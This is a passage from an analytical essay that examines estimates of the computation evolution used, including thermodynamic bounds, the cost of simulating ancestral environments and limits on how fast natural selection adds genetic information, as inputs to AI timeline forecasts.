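He doesn't put a number on it, but an example shows the scale. Suppose each of a million animals is equally likely to carry either of two versions of a gene, and selection leaves only one version in the next million. This removes a million bits of uncertainty, so the entropy term at room temperature is 3 × 10^-15 joules. A human brain uses that much energy in far less than a trillionth of a second.

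Almost all the energy that evolution used went into waste and into the work of growing, moving and breeding, which animals must do before selection can act on them. Physics doesn't determine how much of this work a search for intelligence needs. The formula gives no useful lower bound on the energy needed to build an intelligent machine, and no reason to think that evolution's energy use was close to the minimum.

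Wolpert also explains why organisms can't reach the minimum energy use even for the computing they do. A process reaches that minimum only by running extremely slowly, and an impala has to decide quickly how to flee from a tiger. Noisy outputs need less energy than precise ones, so he expects selection to favor organisms that are precise only where precision helps them survive and reproduce.

His result does imply a ceiling on the rate of computation if humanity stays on the Earth's surface and powers its computers with sunlight alone. At the minimum of 10^-19 joules per FLOP, the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would support about 10^36 FLOP/s, enough to perform the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP in a day. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* puts the latest chips at about 10^-11 joules per FLOP. At that efficiency, the same computation would take all the absorbed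 sunlight for 250,000 years, so it would be impractical without far more efficient hardware.

### Replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a brain

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter bound than Erdil's. They kept the idea of a planetary energy budget but replaced the Landauer limit with the number of FLOP a person performs per joule. In one version they divided the brain's computing speed by the brain's power consumption, and in the other by the whole body's, calculated from the calories a person eats.

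They argue that the result is still an upper bound, because a joule in a human being yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. The Earth reflects some sunlight back into space and the atmosphere absorbs some, which together remove about half of it before it can reach a living thing. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

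*Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet that accompanies the draft, gives each result as the energy in the system divided by the energy needed for one FLOP. The draft doesn't list the values used. The next table reconstructs them, and the reconstructed values reproduce five of the published results to within about 1%. All five start from 1.73 × 10^26 joules.

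| Published result | FLOP | Values that reproduce it | Same values over a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, upper bound | 6.19 × 10^46 | All the energy, 2.8 × 10^-21 joules per FLOP | 2 × 10^54 |
| Brain, upper bound | 6.07 × 10^40 | 7% of the energy, 10^17 FLOP/s from 20 watts | 2 × 10^48 |
| Body, upper bound | 1.67 × 10^40 | 7% of the energy, 10^17 FLOP/s from 73 watts | 5 × 10^47 |
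| Brain, best guess | 8.67 × 10^37 | 1% of the energy, 10^15 FLOP/s from 20 watts | 3 × 10^45 |
| Body, best guess | 1.79 × 10^37 | 1% of the energy, 10^15 FLOP/s from 97 watts | 6 × 10^44 |

The computing speeds are the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and his central figure. The wattages for the body correspond to 1,500 and 2,000 kilocalories a day. On this reading, Ahuja and Schmidt assumed for their upper bounds that 7% of the Earth's sunlight went into computation, and for their best guesses that 1% did.

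The problem is the total energy. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 1.73 × 10^17 watts, which adds up to 1.73 × 10^26 joules in a billion seconds, or 32 years, and 5.5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt most likely multiplied watts by a billion years without converting the years into seconds, which would make every result about 30 million times too low. The last column of the table corrects for this.

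The published bounds don't follow from the method described in the draft, even if the reconstruction is wrong in its details. At the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, the sunlight that the Earth absorbs in a billion years would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A total of 6 × 10^40 FLOP would mean that only about one part in three million of that energy went into computation, and the draft contains no argument for a share that small.

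With the time corrected, the upper bounds are above Erdil's 10^45, and the best guesses fall on either side of it. This agreement between the best guesses and Erdil's figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two calculations use nearly the same numbers. The brain's 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP is about seven million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Erdil's cuts for erasures per FLOP and for distance from the limit multiply to between one million and a hundred million, so he had in effect already assumed an efficiency close to the brain's. His share of energy, between 0.1% and 1%, is also close to their 1%.

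### A speed limit from quantum mechanics

The largest published estimate of life's computation is based on the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a physical system can change. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from its current one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 such changes per second. The energy only has to be present in the system, whereas the Landauer limit applies to energy released as heat.

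Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, used this theorem to argue that scientists greatly underestimate how much living things compute. His argument concerns protein fibers in the internal skeleton of cells, which contain tryptophan, a molecule that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. His group found signs at room temperature that many tryptophan molecules in a fiber can share a single photon and emit it faster than one molecule would alone, an effect called superradiance. The theorem limits a system with the energy of one such photon to about 10^15 operations per second. Kurian estimates the fibers' maximum at about 10^13, based on how quickly they emit light.

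He multiplies this speed by the number of fibers on Earth. Organisms whose cells have a nucleus contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon. He assumes a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell and 100 fibers per cell, and gets roughly 10^41 operations per second. He also assumes that the amount of life has stayed constant since the Earth formed, and gets a total of 10^60 operations. His inputs multiply to only about 7 × 10^58, but the difference matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

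The experiments are evidence that the fibers share light, but they don't show that a cell uses this to process information, let alone that it contributes to intelligence. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of the carbon, so nearly all of the operations Kurian counts take place in plants.

The energy supply also makes it hard to accept that life performs 10^41 operations per second. If each operation used up one ultraviolet photon, they would take about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian argues that some quantum processes avoid the Landauer limit, so he could answer that the operations need not use up energy. Even then, the average operation could erase no more than about a two-thousandth of a bit, because the sunlight that the Earth absorbs is enough to erase only about 4 × 10^37 bits per second at 300 kelvin. Kurian also calculates that a human brain running its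 fibers at the maximum rate would give off up to 100,000 watts, while a real brain uses about 20.

He presents his estimate as an upper bound on what these materials could do. It is too high to help a forecaster, as his own attempt at a date shows. He supposes that human-made computers performed 10^36 operations in the last two years, which he considers an overestimate, and that the amount doubles every two years. Computers would then match life's 10^60 operations in about 160 years. If life's total were Cotra's 10^41, the same formula would give 33 years. Neither date is a forecast of machine intelligence, because the formula counts the operations of all the world's computers on every kind of task, not those of a single search for an intelligent design.

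### Whether the estimates confirm one another

A reader of Ahuja and Schmidt's public summary thought that their method, if it worked roughly as they described, would be an important robustness check for the evolution anchor. This is right, because the method doesn't rely on an estimate of the number of worms. But once the error in units is corrected, their upper bounds are millions of times higher than Cotra's 10^41. Any higher bound would be compatible with her figure, so theirs don't make it more likely to be right. Their original figures, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, are probably close to hers only because of the error.

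An energy calculation that assumes a more realistic share for nervous systems can come close to Cotra's total. Suppose, in round numbers, that plants and algae store 0.1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, that animals eat a tenth of that, and that nervous systems use 2% of what animals eat. Nervous systems then receive two millionths of the sunlight, or about 250 billion watts. At a human brain's efficiency, that gives just over 10^25 FLOP/s, which is Cotra's rate for all the world's nematodes. Each of the three shares could be several times too high or too low, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that her rate is not wildly inconsistent with the food available.

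Kurian also estimates how many operations animals' neurons would perform if they computed only by firing. He starts with 2 billion tonnes of carbon in animals and assumes that 1% of it is in neurons, that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram, and that each performs 1,000 operations per second. The result is again about 10^25 operations per second. He puts the total for all of animal history at about 10^40, although at that rate animals would need only about 30 million years to reach it.

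The rate matches Cotra's even though the inputs differ. Kurian's figures imply 2 × 10^22 neurons in the world. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms would have 3 × 10^23, about fifteen times as many. But her estimate works out to only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirtieth of what Kurian allows, so the two differences nearly cancel. Because the inputs disagree this much, each estimate gives only weak support to the other's total.

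The energy calculation and Cotra's count also use the same reasoning about synapses and signals to estimate how much computation nervous tissue performs, so comparing the two can't test that reasoning. If each signal were equivalent to a hundred times more FLOP than Carlsmith's central figure implies, both totals would rise a hundredfold and would agree as well as before. Reaching 10^41 by a second route can therefore support Cotra's estimate of how much nervous tissue there has been, but not her conversion of its activity into FLOP. It also can't show that nervous activity was the right thing to count, because both calculations leave out the bodies and surroundings that determined which animals survived.

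## The cost of simulating the environment in which animals evolved

A worm that finds food faster than its neighbours leaves more offspring only if its gut can digest the food and nothing eats the worm first. Selection acted on whole animals in a physical world that nobody had to simulate. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings as well as their nervous systems, but Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the nervous systems.

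*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* concludes that neurons have no privileged position in evolution, though counting them seems natural. When a child learns, activity in the brain changes the brain itself, so it makes sense to count that activity as the work of learning. Evolution improves DNA instead, and an animal's neural activity affects the DNA of later generations only through the number of offspring the animal leaves. The same is true of its heartbeat, its digestion and the weather.

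### Lin's three missing parts

Jennifer Lin's prize-winning review of April 2022 identifies three missing parts, one of which is the range of designs that a rerun of evolution would have to search. By Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, the other two are an environment about as complex as the Earth's and simulated bodies through which the brains could sense the environment and act on it. Without bodies, a better brain could not do better in the world, so selection could not favor it.

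She thought simulating the environment might take a significant fraction of the total computation, but gave no figure. She did not expect it to delay progress, because virtual reality was already good.

Lin is more worried about the range of designs. She argues in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains one capable of reaching AGI and can also be searched efficiently. Brains have more complicated wiring than the artificial networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards, and the wiring changes during an animal's life. Multiplying the number of designs by the computation needed to test each would in principle give an upper bound, but this requires knowing which designs to include.

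In the discussion under *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a reader described the disagreement between Lin and Cotra as one of intuition. He said that Lin thought it about 50% likely, and Cotra 10%, that brains depend on some design that current methods lack and that an imitation of evolution would miss. He himself considered even 5% generous. Lin accepted this description and replied that uncertainty about such a design might matter more to a forecast than the rest of the calculation.

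### From Minecraft to the weather

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere focuses on the environment. He compares rerunning evolution to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which needs a simulated board as well as a neural network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but he did not know how large or detailed a world would have to be for intelligent life to evolve in it.

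He gave two examples to show how wide the range is. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. For a planet as large as the Earth with a complex atmosphere, he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather and climate supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and noted that simulating everything below the atmosphere would take more computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt turned the examples into totals by assuming that the hardware runs for a billion years. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Both totals again use 10^16 seconds for a billion years, and the atmosphere figure is for the Earth Simulator, a much slower machine than Sempere's. With Sempere's supercomputer and the correct number of seconds, simulating the atmosphere would take 2 × 10^33 FLOP. That is still 50 million times smaller than Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP,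 so adding it would barely change that total.

These totals also rest on the assumption that a simulated year takes a year to run. The Earth Simulator simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of weather would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, not much more than Minecraft would take.

Neither example shows that the environment takes little computation to simulate, because neither world is known to be detailed enough for intelligent life to evolve. A weather model contains no animals, and Minecraft has only a few simple ones. Sempere therefore left other researchers to work out the least detailed world in which natural selection would produce intelligent life, and how much computation that world would take. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the first question and made little headway. They considered simulating only as much detail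 as animals can perceive, but animals can't see the microbes that infect them, and microbes have strongly influenced which animals survive.

### Counting atoms

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* avoids the question of detail by simulating nearly everything. Its reasoning is that DNA is the thing that evolves, so a true upper bound should start at the level of molecules. It supposes that each atom takes one calculation per second and multiplies these factors:

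10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 calculation per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 calculations

The essay gives totals of 10^40 atoms and 10^70 calculations, but multiplying its own factors gives 10^44 atoms and 10^60 calculations. Ahuja and Schmidt also got 10^60 calculations and believed the printed total was a typo. The corrected figure is still 10^19 times Cotra's estimate.

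The factor of a million for other life and the environment has no stated basis. It is large enough to cover every living thing, but the atmosphere alone contains about 2 × 10^44 atoms and the oceans about a thousand times more, so it does not cover most of the planet.

One calculation per atom per second is a much larger underestimate, as the essay acknowledges. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that chemists usually simulate them in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. Even with a single calculation per atom at each step, the total would be 10^75 calculations. The real number would be higher because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it.

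A bound of 10^60 or 10^75 is useless for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. According to the essay, engineers probably won't need that much computation, since they can study working human brains. The essay concludes only that people should be less certain about the arrival date.

### Running a process and simulating it

Erdil's bound of 10^45 FLOP is based on the Earth's energy supply. It doesn't apply to a simulation of the Earth, because simulating an event can take far more energy than the event itself.

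A covered glass of water at room temperature shows why. It holds about 8 × 10^24 molecules, which collide constantly without using up any energy. An ordinary computer simulating them would have to overwrite each molecule's old position with its new one, which erases information. If it erased just one bit per molecule every femtosecond, the Landauer limit implies that simulating the glass in real time would take at least 2 × 10^19 watts, about 140 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

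The same applies to the atom-level estimate. If each of its 10^60 calculations erased one bit, the simulation would need about 700,000 times the solar energy that the Earth absorbs in a billion years. A reversible computer could in principle avoid using this energy, because the laws governing the molecules also work backwards, but nobody has built one that could run such a simulation.

A simulation can also use much less energy than the system it simulates. Forecasting a storm takes a tiny fraction of the storm's energy, because forecasters need its path and not the position of every raindrop. A planet's energy budget is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the energy needed to simulate the planet, which depends on how much detail can be left out.

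### Whether a coarse world would do

Cotra anticipated part of the objection in her report. She argued that supplying text, images and video takes almost no computation, and that programs which play video games use roughly as much computation as the games. She thought it likely, though not certain, that environments would continue to need no more computation than the systems training in them. Sempere replied in the comments under his post that this did not sound very confident, and that the lack of confidence was a problem for people using the evolution anchor as a real upper bound.

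Cotra estimates that animals' nervous systems together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. One commenter argued that adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate their surroundings would leave the total at 10^25, to the nearest power of ten. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this addition would provide roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on a side would get 10^12 FLOP/s, about what a good graphics card delivers. The commenter thought that was probably enough, especially if the simulation used a smaller planet or less computation for empty areas.

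Sempere had doubts about dividing the world up this way, because animals and objects would cross from one square to the next, and a simulation that skipped empty areas would have to keep those areas consistent with the rest. Running time is also a difficulty. To fit a billion years into ten, the simulation would have to run 100 million times faster than real time, and the Earth Simulator simulated weather only 57 times faster. The commenter agreed that delays would stretch such a run to dozens of years at least, but considered this irrelevant to whether the computation would work. Sempere answered that the amount of computation would then no longer be enough to predict a date.

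The commenter also worked out a version in which each of the 10^21 worms has its own surroundings, simulated at 10^11 FLOP/s, which raises the total by seven orders of magnitude. He didn't think the worms mattered that much and preferred to allow one graphics card for each human-sized creature. But worms account for nearly all of Cotra's total. If they are important enough to include, the simulation needs surroundings in which their behaviour makes a difference.

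The next table puts these proposals side by side, using 10^16 seconds throughout.

| Simulated world | FLOP/s | Total FLOP | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 20 trillion times smaller |
| Atmosphere, on the Earth Simulator | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 250 billion times smaller |
| A graphics card for every ten-metre square | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 | Half as large |
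| Separate surroundings for every worm | 10^32 | 10^48 | 10 million times larger |
| One calculation per atom per second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times larger |

Misha Yagudin, who discussed the argument with Sempere, suggested judging the size of the error by how much computation the environment adds relative to the neurons. An extra 10% is within the model's precision, an equal amount is concerning, ten times as much is a mistake, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster. The proposals in the table cover all four cases.

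Choosing a coarse world also weakens the reason for trusting the anchor. Evolution's total is persuasive because evolution did produce intelligence, but nobody has seen the process succeed in a simpler world. Ahuja and Schmidt stopped working on the question partly because they would have been estimating what evolution might have needed instead of what it used. A full-detail simulation would keep the guarantee that the process can succeed, but it would require computation on a scale like that of the atom-level estimate.

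The missing cost could greatly change the anchor's date. Another commenter pointed out that the cost of simulating environments may not fall as fast as the cost of training neural networks, so Cotra's assumed gains from software may not apply. Her assumed gains are also limited. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the price of computing in her model falls to a millionth of its 2020 level over about fifty years, after which only economic growth increases what a project can afford. At 3% growth a year, each further tenfold increase takes 78 years, so the seven extra orders of magnitude for the worms would delay the date by centuries.

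The effect on Cotra's overall forecast is much smaller, because the anchor has only 10% of the weight. Sempere suggested that most readers should change their views by 0.1% to 10%, and by more if they had relied heavily on the anchor. The commenter who proposed the graphics cards had treated the anchor only as a loose bound, and said that six more orders of magnitude would hardly change his view. But he agreed that anyone who used it to argue for AGI by 2100 should take seriously the computation needed to simulate the environment.

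### Training environments in 2025 and 2026

The strongest AI models of 2025 and 2026 needed very little simulation of an environment. They learned first from stored text, then practised on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. By the standard estimate of two FLOP per parameter for each word fragment, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 fragments. Testing the resulting program for a minute on the desktop processor in Sempere's Minecraft example takes at most about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, a thousandth as much. For this kind of training, Cotra was right that running the model takes more computation than running its environment.

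Engineers can build very capable systems without simulating a planet. This is only weak evidence about what evolution needed, because people wrote the text used to train those systems.

Some agents train in worlds that a neural network generates. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of Minecraft to predict how the screen would change after each action, then practised inside its own predictions. It could sometimes find diamonds in the actual game, a task that takes thousands of actions. Generating its world required a high-end chip capable of up to about 10^15 FLOP/s, some 2,000 times Sempere's figure for the game, even though that world contained only what a player would see. Giving ten billion large animals a world of that kind would take about 10^25 FLOP/s, as much as Cotra allows for all nervous systems.

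Go is a better example of a world that takes little compute to simulate but requires skill. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Competition between animals could make a coarse world demanding in the same way. However, the only way to win at Go is to play well, while simulated physics often allows other ways to succeed. Researchers who evolve artificial creatures regularly find them exploiting bugs that nobody had noticed. In one early experiment, creatures selected for speed achieved it by growing tall and falling over. A world built to produce intelligence would have to prevent such shortcuts, and nobody knows how much detail that would take.

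## How much information natural selection can add per generation

A useful new version of a gene spreads because animals with the old version die sooner or leave fewer offspring. Parents can produce only so many offspring to make up for these losses, so a species can't replace all of its old genes at once. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this reasoning to calculate a limit on how fast evolution can proceed, and other researchers later restated the limit in bits of information. The limit would matter for forecasts of machine intelligence if it also applied to machines that improve by trial and selection.

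### Haldane's cost of selection

Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, go through Haldane's argument step by step. In a population of N adults, let p be the share with the new version of a gene, and suppose that 1 − s animals with the old version survive for every one with the new version. In each generation, about s(1 − p)N animals die that would have lived if they had carried the new version. Haldane called these selective deaths. Adding them up from a starting share p0 until every animal has the new version gives a simple total:

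selective deaths = N × ln(1/p0)

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the strength of selection, s, because stronger selection kills more animals per generation but finishes sooner. If one animal in 10,000 starts with the new version, the total is 9.2N. It is typically about twice that for animals with two copies of each gene, and Haldane used 30N to be cautious. He assumed, on the limited evidence of the time, that at most a tenth of deaths could be selective. At 0.1N per generation, 30N deaths take 300 generations. For a species with 25-year generations, that is one replacement every 7,500 years, or fewer than a thousand in the roughly seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

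Biologists then found that the proteins of related species differ by more than this limit seemed to allow. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most of the differences have no effect on survival, so they spread by chance, without requiring selective deaths.

The limit was also too strict. Haldane had compared the average animal with an ideal one that carried every improvement then spreading through the population. Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970 that such an animal probably doesn't exist. In a population of a million, with improvements that each raise fitness by 1%, comparing the average animal with the best one present reduces the spacing between substitutions from 300 generations to about 20.

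In 1971, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately calculated the limit from the number of surplus offspring, without comparing animals to an ideal one. If each adult has k offspring for selection to choose among, each animal has one copy of every gene, and a favored variant starts at frequency p0, replacements must be at least ln(1/p0)/ln k generations apart. For p0 = 1/10,000, the spacing is 97 generations with k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's tenth, and 13 generations with k = 2.

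Matheson and colleagues tested the assumption that at most a tenth of deaths are selective, using data from an experiment with 517 strains of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of location, watering and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. A general cap of 10% therefore looks too low, although wild plants probably lose more seedlings to bad luck than potted plants do. Matheson and colleagues also conclude that there is no general formula for the speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life, because a death at one stage can make room for survivors at another.

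### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the genetic information that selection adds through these deaths. He defined it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would come about by chance. Suppose half of a population has version A of a gene, the other half has version B, and every animal with B dies before breeding. Selection has then added one bit by removing half a generation, because A and B were equally likely. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. One child in eight survives, so selection can add at most three bits.

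Haldane's replacements fit the same rule. A gene version that one animal in 10,000 carries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over by luck, so selection that makes it take over adds log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits. When selection removes half of the offspring (k = 2), the replacement takes 13.3 generations, so selection adds one bit per generation.

Kimura estimated that ongoing gene replacements lower a population's fitness by about 0.2, which corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that at that rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals gained around 10^8 bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

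In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden restates a limit he first published in 1995. He counts information in bodies and behaviour, not in DNA. For example, a species with only blue eyes has one bit more than a species with an even mixture of blue and brown. He puts the long-run maximum at log2(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per couple, so the maximum for four offspring is one bit. The limit applies to all of a species' adaptations combined, so selection for disease resistance leaves fewer bits for selection on the brain.

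Animals have had brains for more than half a billion years, or about 100 million generations by Worden's estimate. He assumes, for illustration, that the brain's share of new information is a tenth of a bit per generation. This limits the design of any animal brain to roughly ten million bits, about as much as the text of two ordinary books. At the same rate, the seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees would have added about 28,000 bits, or 0.3% of the total.

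Worden considers the last two million years, when the human brain grew fastest, and concludes that at most a few percent of its design arose in that period. He infers that language must rely mainly on abilities that other primates already had. According to Tim Tyler's essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Worden's 1995 paper went further and denied that humans have an inborn device for learning language, because there had been no time for one to evolve.

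One of Worden's arguments about language fails on his own numbers. The linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues proposed that grammar depends on a single mental operation that arose in one step within the last 200,000 years. Worden rejects this because he supposes that the operation needed 24 bits of new design, and he puts the chance that anyone in a breeding population of about 10,000 would have it by luck at one in 2,000. But 200,000 years is about 8,000 generations, so an event with that chance per generation would be expected to happen about four times.

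Forecasters face a larger difficulty because a few bits of design information can have a large effect. A single mutation that keeps brain cells dividing for longer could enlarge the whole brain. Worden thinks humans differ from other primates mostly in having more brain circuits rather than different ones. AI developers do something similar when they train a larger network of the same design, which adds almost no design information. Even a strict limit on bits per generation would therefore not limit how fast intelligence can grow.

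### MacKay's model of recombination

The physicist David MacKay arrived at a very different rate in 1999. As Worden describes MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good sites. In each generation, the population doubles, then the less fit half dies.

If each of the G sites in a genome starts with an even chance of being good, the average genome has G/2 good sites, with a standard deviation of half the square root of G. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. For a genome of 10^8 sites, that is 4,000 more good sites in one generation.

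The rate of gain depends on whether the species reproduces sexually. If animals copy themselves, the best genomes soon take over and further progress depends on new mutations, so the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, and some children combine the good sites of both. This keeps the population varied, so selection can raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation. MacKay concluded that a sexual species can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 sites.

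Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines the information he counts, and that real fitness isn't a sum of independent parts. A protein works only if its whole chain folds correctly, and a series of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one of its enzymes is missing, so Worden thinks fitness is at least a product of its parts. He also can't see how sex would help a new trait displace an old one. He considers a trait that needs 40 bits of design, improves fitness by 20%, and evolves in ten stages, each with 4 bits and a 2% benefit. He calculates that each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the whole trait takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation.

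Multiplication alone doesn't undermine MacKay's model. Selection in the model depends only on how the animals rank, and ranking them by the product of many factors gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. In Worden's example, the ten stages also spread one after another, whereas recombination allows many improvements to spread at the same time.

The objection has more force when the value of one gene depends heavily on others. Barton, in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (2017), finds that the standard model of selection on many small genetic differences still applies when genes interact, provided that selection on each gene is weak compared with chance. At the other extreme, when every site affects the value of every other, Peck and Waxman report in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (2025) that a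 simulated genome with five million sites stops evolving after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would make it worse. Real organisms lie between these cases, so √G is not a general rate for living things, though it shows that one bit is not a general maximum.

### A bound that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without selection. This gives the definition that Worden found missing in MacKay's work, and they prove a general bound for it:

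information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here k is the number of parents per child that selection chooses, two for most sexual species, and N is the population size. C measures how much animals differ in their expected number of offspring. If half have none and the rest have twice the average, C is one bit. Earlier limits were close to C alone, so the new bound is higher by a factor of kN.

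Population size matters because every birth involves a separate choice of parents. Under strong selection, these choices all favor the same genes, so they are redundant. If one animal in 100 has an improvement and only that animal can breed, the improvement takes over in a single generation. C and the information gained are then both log2(100), or 6.6 bits. Under weak selection, the many choices can favor different genes, and the population can gain up to N bits for each unit of C. Kimura's and Worden's models gave the stricter limit because they left out chance.

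The same measure changes how fast MacKay's model appears to gain information. The first round of selection raises the probability of a good version at each site from 50% to 50.004%, which adds only about half a bit across all 10^8 sites. Later rounds add more because they push the probabilities further from 50%. With thorough shuffling, selection would settle all the sites in about 25,000 generations, an average of 4,000 bits per generation. The new bound allows this rate in a population of a few thousand.

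Selection also has to protect old information from mutation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* describes how Yudkowsky combined a gain of about one bit per generation with a mammalian mutation rate of 10^-8 per DNA letter, and concluded that selection could maintain at most 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes. His simulation of a sexual population then failed to match this result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that halving the mutation rate quadrupled the amount selection could maintain, an inverse-square relationship. Hledík and colleagues give a formula with the same relationship for large populations.

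For a population of 10,000 with Yudkowsky's mutation rate, their formula for weak selection allows about 10^12 bits for each unit of C, compared with 7 × 10^7 for strong selection. They also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each under weak selection, and the population kept 88 bits of information at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation.

### Total bits and the size of the genome

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 DNA letters. At two bits per letter, it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues estimate how quickly selection could fill it, assuming a population of 10,000, two parents per child and a C of 0.03. This gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could add 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the genome's capacity.

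| Estimate | Bits | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, design of any animal brain | 10^7 | 0.2% |
| Kimura, gained since the start of the Cambrian | 10^8 | 2% |
| Yudkowsky, most that selection can maintain | 2 × 10^8 | 3% |
| Peck and Waxman, two bits for each letter that selection protects | 4 × 10^8 | 7% |
| Hledík and colleagues, possible in a million generations | 6 × 10^8 | 10% |

Four of these estimates are within a factor of six of one another, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Peck and Waxman present theirs only to show what is wrong with it. In their extreme case, almost every letter of the genome is still random when evolution stops, yet any change is harmful. Counting the letters that selection protects would give ten million bits for a genome that selection had barely altered.

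Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that our ancestors gained 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. But over Worden's 100 million generations, the bound of 600 bits per generation would allow a gain of ten times what the human genome can hold. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that human intelligence evolved as fast as selection allowed.

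### Experiments with digital organisms

Biologists can't measure how information built up in a real lineage because they lack the DNA of its extinct members, so *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) relies on computer simulations for evidence that evolution increases information. One kind of simulation uses digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. In 2000, Christoph Adami and two colleagues let such programs evolve without sex and examined which instructions could vary freely and which had become fixed. As the programs adapted, more of their instructions came to carry information about how to survive.

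Richard Lenski, Adami and two other researchers showed in 2003 how much the intermediate steps matter. They rewarded programs for performing logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. In 23 of 50 populations, the programs evolved the hardest operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit. When they rewarded only this operation, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

These experiments support Worden's view that a complex trait has to evolve in small stages. They give little support for treating his limit as a cap on speed in years, because a digital generation can take seconds.

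### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which gets much more information from each step than natural selection does. After the network produces an answer for a training example, software measures the error and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The backward calculation takes only about twice as much computation as producing the answer.

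An animal's life gives natural selection far less information, since the only result that counts is how many offspring it leaves. An engineer who got only one such number from each run would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network after each change to learn which way to adjust every parameter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, that would take about 175 billion runs.

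GPT-3 went through roughly 100,000 updates in training. At one bit per update, it would have learned about 12 kilobytes, which is too little for a program that could write fluent prose on thousands of subjects. Each update used up to 3.2 million word fragments, and the text supplied the correct answer for every fragment. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that networks of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For GPT-3 to reach that level, each update would have had to add around six million bits, or about two bits per fragment.

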